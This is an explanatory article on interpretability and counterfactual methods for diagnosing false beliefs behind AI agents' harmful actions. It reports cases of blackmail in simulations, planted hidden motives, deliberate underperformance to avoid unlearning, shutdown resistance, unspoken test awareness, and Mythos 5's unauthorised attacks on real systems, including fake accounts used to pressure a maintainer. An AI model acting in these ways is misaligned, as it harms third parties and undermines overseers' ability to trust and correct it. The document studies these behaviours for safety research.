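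All these counts compare the readings with the input text, so they are subject to a version of the labelling trap. If the agent mistakes a live volume for a test copy, "test copy" is the correct reading, but a fact-checker would count it as an invention. The replication on Qwen reduced invented names by rewarding the verbalizer for names that appear in the input. This probably makes readings more trustworthy in general, but it could also train the verbalizer to leave out the model's mistakes.

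Some readings capture something the model uses. In one experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number while the system prompt implied a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings, rebuilt the activations from the edited text, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. But the setup was fragile, and the original behavior didn't seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

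### Unspoken beliefs about being in a test

The paper's main finding concerns models that seem to recognize a test without mentioning it. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one run Claude chose not to and never mentioned a test, but a reading of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

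To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and produced a reading for each. A language model then checked whether any of the 50 readings referred to a test. Its judgments matched those of human graders on 97% of a sample of 186. The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

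| Transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness | A belief in a test would be |
|---|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% | True |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% | True |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent | 4% (2 of 50) | False |
| Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% | False |

The share was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test.

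On the benchmarks, the model suspected a test without saying so, and it was right. That suspicion is a false belief only when the situation is real, and the readings offer little evidence that the model often makes this mistake in ordinary use. The two internal coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so their readings probably reflected the topic. The Claude security incidents discussed later involve concern about mistaking a real system for a simulated one.

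The rates depend heavily on the counting rule, since one positive reading out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as showing awareness. If the checker wrongly flagged 0.1% of readings, and the errors were independent, the rule would count about 5% of transcripts with no real signs of awareness (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The rule also counts readings such as "Consistent with swebench task format", although a model could recognize a familiar format without concluding that the task is a test.

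Nobody can observe what Claude really believed, so the researchers checked whether the rates changed when the belief should have changed. Besides comparing evaluations with real use, they tried two manipulations:

- They pushed Claude's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being in a test. The rate rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

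This is reasonable evidence that the readings track something about test awareness, but it doesn't show that the percentages are calibrated. In the blackmail simulation, the readings showed awareness less often than Claude's own text did. This may be partly because they covered only fifty of the response's thousands of tokens, but even readings taken right beside Claude's statement that it was in a test didn't show that belief. If no reading shows a belief, an investigator can't conclude that the model doesn't hold it.

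### The hidden-motivation audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a motive that researchers had planted in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Because the study didn't exist, the motive rested on a false belief.

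The auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that could talk to the model and use a set of tools. It succeeded if it found that the model knew that its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA readings that mentioned "known reward model biases".

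This is a clear improvement, but more than 85% of these audits still failed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* objects that the comparison makes NLAs look more useful than they are, because an auditor who can search the documents finds the invented study almost immediately. The paper itself reports that NLAs brought no benefit when auditors could search the documents. The objection matters less for finding silent false beliefs, because an investigator often won't know which documents to search, or may not have them.

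The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the model's midpoint. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. An investigator who tried only the later layer could have wrongly concluded that the model had no such idea.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some information about the invented study. A mention of the study might therefore come partly from those weights rather than from the activation the verbalizer was reading. For this audit, either source would help find the motive. But if we want to know what an agent believed when it issued a particular command, information from the verbalizer's weights could mislead us.

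### Asking questions with activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the system prompt behind a conversation. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words before or after the activations. An investigator inserts activations into the oracle's prompt and adds a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

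The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, models had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It correctly answered about 14% of questions about the person for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were often wrong, and they tended to guess because nobody had trained them to express uncertainty.

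A correct answer may not be strong evidence either. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. For example, the oracle could recover "orders-2" and "cleaning up" and guess that the agent took the volume for a copy, as a reader of the log might.

An oracle is convenient when we already have a suspicion, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed their own oracles' scores by up to 10%. They also found that false answers from oracles were harder to spot than false statements in NLA readings, because the oracle could give a plausible account that fit the question. An unprompted mention of a test copy in an NLA reading is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the agent think this is a test copy?"

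### Near misses and missing causes

To be useful to an investigator, a reading has to separate a true account from a similar false one, such as "the volume is a copy" from "the volume is live". Denamganaï tested this with short accounts of real conversations and rival accounts that differed in one or two claims. The score is 0% if the evidence helps no more than shuffled evidence and 100% if it allows a perfect ranking. A language model using the NLA readings scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers and 92% to 100% with the transcript. The NLA readings were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

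A reading can also mention a cause and its effect without connecting them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood gave two models survey questions with and without some pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. A word-based classifier could tell from the readings which answer the model gave, with a score of at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored only about 0.58 to 0.60 at telling whether the pressure had changed the answer. In one of these comparisons, a probe on the same activations reached 0.86, so the readings had left out information that the activations contained.

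Kantamneni, Ong and Marks, who worked on the NLA paper, later helped test the tools on natural behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an agent predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread code because two parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them almost eliminated the error. Neither NLAs nor activation oracles improved the agent's predictions over the transcript alone. For edits that did change the behavior, the NLA readings explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

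Karvonen, Ong and colleagues think planted motives are easier to find because they look out of place, as a mention of reward models does in a conversation about recipes. Natural causes are usually already in the prompt. An unstated false belief could resemble either. For example, "test copy" would stand out in a reading if nothing in the log mentioned tests, but it would be easy to overlook if the account also contained real test copies.

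They also question how much the readings helped in the paper's case studies. Given only a description of each strange behavior, including the language switching, Claude Opus could guess the cause that the researchers had found with the NLA. The readings may still have made the right guess seem more likely than others, but these cases don't show that an investigator needed them.

### Using a reading as a hypothesis

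A reading is best used to suggest what to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust themes more than details and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because recurring claims were more often true in their tests. If "test copy" appears at only one token, it may be an invention, but if it appears at many tokens between the volume listing and the deletion, it deserves a proper test. Even a recurring claim may be false, because neighboring activations share much of their content and the verbalizer may make the same mistake about each of them.

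The next step is to check whether a tool that fails in different ways gives the same result. In one of the paper's cases, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The readings suggested that Claude had already worked out 491. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also showed that an earlier answer ending in 91 contributed more than the calculator's answer.

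For orders-2, an investigator could write down the suspected belief and train a probe for it on other volumes. An activation oracle would be a weaker check because it can produce the same plausible guess as the verbalizer. As with the PocketOS agent's confession, a reading adds little evidence if a model given only the log produces the same belief.

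## Testing whether a belief drives the action

An agent can hold a false belief that didn't cause its mistake. Suppose a probe and several activation readings all suggest that the agent believed the volume orders-2 was a test copy. It might have deleted the volume even if it had known the truth, either to free up space or because it deletes anything whose name ends in "-2". To find out, we can correct the belief and see whether the agent still deletes the volume.

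### The correction test

The test uses copies of the run, cut off just before the deletion, in a harmless replica of the account:

1. Run the agent from this point many times without any changes, and count the deletions.
2. Add a true statement that contradicts the suspected belief, such as a line in the volume listing saying that orders-2 serves the live shop. Change nothing else, and run the agent as many times again.
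3. In both sets of runs, check what the agent believes, using a probe, its reasoning text or a separate question.
4. Compare the two deletion rates.

It is tempting to skip the third step, but the rates are hard to interpret without it. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Deletions fall | Deletions stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The belief changes** | The false belief probably contributed to the deletion, unless the edit also worked as a warning. | The deletion doesn't depend on this belief alone. The cause could be a wrong goal, a slip, a reflex or another false belief. |
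| **The belief doesn't change** | The edit worked in some other way, or the belief measurement is wrong. | The correction failed, so we still don't know whether the belief matters. |

If an AI keeps acting the same way after a correction, the correction may have failed to change its belief. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson describe an arithmetic test that DeepSeek R1 often failed on purpose. R1 had read a document saying that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would undergo unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. Its reasoning text suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. The researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum abilities, but R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (35%). In many runs, it acknowledged the new sentence and then found reasons to disregard it. Someone who looked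 only at the rate might have concluded that a misunderstanding did not cause much of the underperformance.

More thorough edits had a much larger effect. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya removed a sentence about deployment that R1 had misread, and made the document longer. In one version, they also marked the section on consequences as for developers only. In another, they moved that section to a changelog, with a note that the developers had removed it so that models wouldn't see it, although the policy still applied. R1 had underperformed in about 60% of runs, and the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2% in the two versions. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to 0%.

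This is good evidence that the misunderstanding mattered, but one of the edits included a comment telling models to ignore the section. That comment could lower the rate without changing what R1 thought the user wanted. The two versions also share some changes, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on investigations of this kind, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can look up the true cause of a model's action.

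### An example with numbers

Suppose the agent deletes orders-2 in 45 of 100 unchanged runs, and in 12 of 100 runs with the true statement. The difference is 33 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 21 to 45 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 10 runs in each set, the standard error would be about 19 points, and a difference of this size could plausibly be luck.

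The remaining 12 deletions need separate analysis. If the agent still treated orders-2 as a copy in most of those runs, a clearer correction might prevent them too. If it knew that the volume was live, the deletions must have another cause.

The original failed run shouldn't count toward the 45, because we chose it for its failure. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a related mistake. If researchers adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves and then change one feature, they should expect less misbehavior whichever feature they change, because they chose the scenario partly on a lucky result. In the volume example, an investigator who tries many cut points and picks the one with the most deletions should rerun the baseline before comparing it with anything.

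They also recommend comparing odds instead of percentages, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than one from 50% to 54%. In the example, the odds of deletion are 45/55 without the correction and 12/88 with it, so the correction divides the odds by 6.

### Placebo edits

A correction can change the action without changing the belief. An agent that already knew orders-2 was live might still stop when told so, because someone evidently thought the fact was worth mentioning. Even a pointless edit can change what a model does. So we also need a placebo edit, which resembles the correction but doesn't correct the suspected belief.

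In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that an experiment without a placebo can mislead. DeepSeek R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone isn't good evidence of sensitivity to gender. In another experiment, changes to the wording or the patient's gender had effects beyond the normal variation between runs in 14 of 24 comparisons. In 12 of those 14, the effect couldn't be distinguished from that of a paraphrase, so rerunning the unchanged prompt isn't a sufficient control.

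The size of the edit matters too. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. The placebo should therefore change about as much text as the correction. But a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

For orders-2, the placebo could be a true statement of the same length about the region where the volume is stored. If the agent deleted the volume in 40 of 100 runs with this statement, the content of the correction would account for 28 points rather than 33. Any single statement might happen to raise or lower the rate, so it is better to try several. *ACE-Align* (2026) used two placebos in a study of simulated survey respondents, changing either the respondent's ID or the first letter of their name. Both had much smaller effects than changing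 the respondent's education.

A neutral statement doesn't control for the warning, though. To do that, we could tell the agent that an unrelated volume, such as invoices-1, serves the live shop. This sounds just as serious but shouldn't change what the agent believes about orders-2. We could also give some copies of the agent the backup job described earlier. If the correction works by changing the belief, those copies should start including orders-2 in the backup. A general warning might make them back up more volumes, but it would give them no reason to single out orders-2.

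Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* includes an edit that was plainly an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. The researchers had told it in advance to allow a shutdown, and it immediately complied in 84% of runs. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it did so in all 1,000 runs. They concluded that Gemini had been unsure which instruction took priority. A commenter objected that an explicit order can override a motive without removing it.

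The researchers also ran a control that removed the conflict without giving this order. When the shutdown message came only after Gemini had submitted its answers, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. This makes it less likely that Gemini has a general desire to survive, although it may still resist a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task.

### What to edit and what to count

The correction should usually go into something the agent reads, such as a file or a command's output, rather than into its reasoning text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone. These sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Resampling until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended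 meaning had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Deleting a sentence can also fail because the model may express the same idea again later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stopped coming back.

The outcome should be either the next action or something investigators can check in every run, such as whether orders-2 is ever deleted. Later steps are hard to compare because the runs diverge. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and it was often on quite different pages.

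The AI may also hold several false beliefs, each enough to cause the action. The PocketOS agent could have thought both that the volume belonged to staging and that it could undo the deletion. Correcting only one of these beliefs might then have no effect. Aditya and Gerson found a similar problem in a scenario where the model Kimi K2.5 often warned investors about a company's surveillance work in Myanmar. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate of warnings only from 65% to 59%. But after the researchers removed several stronger reasons for a warning, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%.

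Three suspected beliefs give eight combinations of corrections, so we could test them all. Järviniemi and colleagues used random combinations because they had 12 features to vary, including threats to the model and instructions to act independently. They collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 scenarios, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misbehavior. But UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, acknowledges that the results provide little evidence about why a feature has its effect. For example, a conflict between the model's goals and those of its operators increased misbehavior. The model might have been pursuing its own goals, or the conflict might only have drawn its attention to the opportunity to misbehave. Checking the suspected belief in each run would help to distinguish between these explanations.

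### Splitting regret into two parts

The correction test shows whether a belief matters, but it doesn't measure how well the action fits the belief. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure this fit in the text maze mentioned earlier, a nine-by-nine grid with 39 open squares. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, it sees the whole maze and whether it has the key, but not its earlier moves. It reasons and then moves left, right, up or down. Nothing in the maze is hidden, so the agent can't go wrong for lack of information.

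The researchers collected 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. They also made the model choose a move immediately, without reasoning. For each decision, they estimated two things:

- The decoded belief comes from probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. Multiplying the three probabilities, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the maze.
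- The inferred values say how good each state seems to the agent. The researchers fitted them to its moves by assuming that the probability of a move is proportional to exp(g), where g is the value of the state it leads to.

They then calculated the expected regret, which is the value the agent can expect to lose compared with an agent that always knows the true state. It is the sum of two parts. R is the belief-action gap defined earlier, the loss from not choosing the best move given the decoded belief. I is the value of perfect information, or how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before it moved:

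I = E[max over a′ of value(a′)] − max over a′ of E[value(a′)]

Here a′ stands for any possible move, and E is the average under the decoded belief.

Suppose the agent could be in one of two positions, and consider only two moves. These numbers are invented:

| Position | Decoded probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 5 |

Going up is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.0 on average, and going right is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. An agent that knew its position would go up at A and right at B, which is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 on average. If the agent goes right, R is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 and I is 5.6 − 4.0 = 1.6, so the expected regret is 2.4. Okcu and colleagues give a larger invented example with nine possible positions. Going right is worth 2.47 on average, going up is worth 3.95, and acting with knowledge of the position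 is worth 5.34. If the agent goes right, R is 1.48 and I is 1.39.

Adding I doesn't help detect a confident false belief. If the agent is certain that it is at A when it is at B, it goes up. R is zero, and I is also zero because the agent thinks it has nothing to learn. We would still have to compare the decoded position with the true one.

These are the average results before and after the model's reasoning:

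| Decisions | Expected regret | Belief-action gap (R) | Value of perfect information (I) | Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| 2,465 with correct probes | 0.676 → 0.554 | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| 762 in states new to the probes | 0.700 → 0.670 | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

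After reasoning, the model's moves fit the decoded belief better, even though the belief was less precise. The second row suggests that many bad moves were slips, because the gap was no smaller when the probes identified the state correctly.

The inferred values are the weakest part of this analysis. Before the agent reasoned, they predicted new moves only slightly better than guessing, and after it reasoned, they predicted fewer than half of them. If the inferred values are wrong, a move can have a large gap even though it was the best one by the agent's actual values. The inferred values also fit better after reasoning, which could explain part of the fall in R.

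Okcu and colleagues offer a partial defense. In a separate maze with four rooms, values fitted to the agent's moves predicted 45.4% of them. Values fitted instead to the best possible moves, using the same activations, reached 96.0% accuracy. So the activations contain enough information to rank the moves, but the agent's choices don't follow that ranking closely. This makes slips more plausible, though it doesn't show that the inferred values are accurate.

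The probes could also account for some of the fall in R. They identified the exact position in 34.8% of new states before reasoning but only 13.1% after it. When a belief is spread over many positions, the average values of the four moves tend to become more similar, which shrinks the gap whatever the agent does.

The three cases in which the model reported a wall and then walked into it don't depend on the inferred values. The model answered 94% of wall questions correctly across 33 states from failed decisions, so its answers in these cases probably weren't lucky guesses. But we can't use three cases that the researchers selected from the failures to estimate how common such slips are.

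### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues also cut off the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the model choose a move immediately. Its choice stopped changing a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model clearly stated its final choice in the reasoning, the forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A correction made late in the reasoning may therefore come after the model has effectively decided, so it is safer to make corrections before the reasoning starts.

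When the model's preferred move changed, its answers about the maze rarely became more or less accurate. During 46 decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked it about the four neighboring squares, the key and the door. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2%). The model sometimes switched from a best move to a worse one while answering all six questions correctly. But the questions covered only its immediate surroundings, so it could have been wrong about the route to the door.

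Changing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's move. The researchers combined the maze from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had moved in a different direction. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move that had originally followed the reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on where the researchers cut the text. It gave the move it had originally made in the maze only 13% to 17%.

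When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70% confident, and it switched 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% confident. A neutral placebo sentence changed the model's choice in 9.6% of cases.

This seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' finding that handwritten sentences have little effect. A likely explanation is that Okcu and colleagues made the model answer right after the new sentence, while Macar and colleagues let it continue reasoning, which gave it a chance to recover.

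The added sentence specified which move the model should make, so none of these changes tested a belief. Adding "there is a wall on your right" would have been closer to a correction test.

Edits to the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move led the model to choose that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all the activations at one layer for up to 12 of the latest reasoning tokens worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model doesn't use this information, since they tried only certain edits and had no edit known to work for comparison. Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the position represented in the taxi model came closer to an internal correction test and usually worked, but that model was much smaller and covered only taxi routes.

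### Finding influences the model never mentions

An investigator who doesn't know which belief to correct can start by changing one feature of the input, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes without that feature appearing as a reason in the reasoning text. This doesn't require access to the activations.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this search for seven models that made decisions about job applications, loans and university admissions. A language model suggested features that might matter, based on a sample of the inputs. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the feature and one with less. The researchers counted the cases in which only one version succeeded. If a feature has no consistent effect, each version should succeed in about half of these cases. They reported a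 feature as an unmentioned influence if one version succeeded significantly more often and the tested model cited the feature in at most 30% of these cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion (about 92 more approvals in 2,500 applications). It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. QwQ-32B favored applicants for a software job who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two Gemma models favored formally written loan applications.

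To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to follow biases and keep them out of its reasoning text. The method detected 34 of 40 such secret biases (85%). When they told the model to state its biases openly, the method correctly flagged none of the 40. These planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones, and the method can detect only features that the language model suggests.

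Comparing the two versions also addresses part of the problem that Yang and colleagues describe, because a model that reacts randomly to any edit should change its decision about equally often in both directions. But if the edits consistently change something else as well, such as the length of the application, the method could attribute the effect to the wrong feature. The researchers tried to prevent this by having a language model check the edits, and it rejected 42% of the suggested features.

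An unmentioned influence can be hard to see in the reasoning, even for someone who knows about it. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. They selected reasoning texts that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model growing portions of these texts. The more text the model received, the more often it chose the wrong answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar way to find where an influence enters, which is to compare two inputs that differ in one attribute and force a decision after each tenth of the reasoning.

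These methods detect influences, which aren't necessarily beliefs. Claude may favor applicants from minority religions without believing anything false about them. In the volume example, we could rename orders-2 to orders-main in the replica and change nothing else. If the agent then deleted the volume much less often, the name must matter, but the agent might believe that a trailing number marks a copy, or it might only have a habit of deleting volumes with such names. To help tell these apart, we could restore the original name and add a true statement that numbers in this account don't distinguish copies from live volumes. A mere habit should persist despite this correction, so if deletions fell by more than they did with a placebo statement, the agent probably held the false belief.

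## Investigating what Claude believed when it attacked real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic said the models did this because they believed their targets were part of a simulation. According to Forkast, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly with the test setup.

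In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected this explanation. The models had regularly called the internet simulated in their reasoning text, but Anthropic now thinks it shouldn't have made strong claims about their beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The investigators already had a false statement, but they needed to find out whether the model believed it and whether it drove the attack.

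### The incidents and three ways to explain them

All the attacks happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

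| Model | What it did | What its reasoning text said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and got into a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | Simulated, then a real company |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
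| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine after it tried and failed to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found the fourth incident later and has studied it much less. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity.

There are three main explanations for attacks like these:

- The model made an honest mistake. It weighed the evidence fairly and got the wrong answer, so better evidence should change its belief and its actions.
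- The model read the evidence in a motivated way, favoring whatever conclusion let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The resulting false belief may be sincere, but it will resist evidence that would convince a neutral reader.
- The model was indifferent. It would have attacked a real target too, so correcting its belief shouldn't stop it.

More than one of these can be true of the same run. A model could also know the truth and lie about it, but Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

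### Mythos 5: a belief that moved away from the evidence

Mythos 5 correctly recognized that its practice network was simulated. After it reached the real internet, it kept calling almost everything simulated. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic checked whether the evidence that the systems were real was too weak. It showed each command's output to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly did so for only about 1%. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. Excluding that 27% raises the 1% figure only to about 1.5%.

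Some of this gap could be reasonable, because the original instance had read that there was no internet access and had been working in a simulated network. Suppose this background made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each new output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent outputs would then multiply the odds of the real internet by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, making the two about equally likely. The actual outputs weren't independent, since a good replica of the internet would produce many of them together, so a fair reader might need far more than ten. But the run had 1,881 actions, and a fair reader would at least have moved toward "real".

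Mythos 5's answers changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero around action 870, when the model underwent compaction and continued from a summary of its earlier work. After a second compaction, the share jumped to about 40%. These shifts suggest that the model's stated belief depended on how the latest summary described the situation as well as on the evidence.

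The model's probability estimates also changed under questioning. At action 81, it gave a 5% chance that its target was a real outside system. By the threshold rule, going ahead made sense only if attacking a real system was less than 19 times as bad as finishing the exercise was good. So even if the model sincerely believed its 5% estimate, the false belief doesn't fully explain the attack, because a more careful agent would have stopped at those odds.

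When an investigator then asked Mythos 5 why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and added that its current step wasn't the harmful one. In cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, this kind of challenge led it to deny any possibility 56% of the time and to stop or scale back only 7% of the time. It had received no new evidence, so the revised estimates look more like justifications than beliefs.

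### Correcting Mythos 5

Anthropic also ran a version of the correction test. It returned to two points before the first harmful step, made the output look more real or more fake (for instance, by adding certificate information), and let the model continue for five turns. With real-looking evidence at the second point, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. The share of reruns in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

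The edits may have changed what Mythos 5 mentioned more than what it believed, so we can't conclude from the reruns that it didn't care whether its target was real. When asked follow-up questions, the model said that its actions would or might affect real people or systems in 17% of reruns with real-looking evidence and in 10% of unedited ones, with overlapping error bars.

A blunter edit had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line to the output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead, which a model indifferent to whether the host was real would have had no reason to do. The line may also have worked as a warning, because ordinary network tools don't indicate that a server isn't a replica. A similar line about an unrelated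 server would be a useful control.

Some of the model's persistence may have had little to do with its beliefs. Anthropic reran the model with an inserted reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

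### Why the activation readings are weak evidence

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 didn't express. For 234 actions, the reasoning text explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA readings indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

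A second tool, the template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" stood out at 11.6% of the tokens in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The difference is small, and the score for a single word is hard to interpret.

Anthropic calls the results weak partly because NLAs can produce made-up details. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one reading, a real payment page had loaded, but "real" might mean only that the page worked. Even an accurate reading may reflect information that the model had just processed but wasn't using, as with the labelling trap for probes.

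The readings also consistently mentioned rationalization for 103 of the 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. One reading described an answer as "building a justification for continuing". This may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

The readings support the same conclusion as the behavioral evidence. Without that evidence, the readings wouldn't be enough to show that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth.

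### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

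AISI's first report was more cautious than Anthropic's earlier one about what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by editing the model's own notes.

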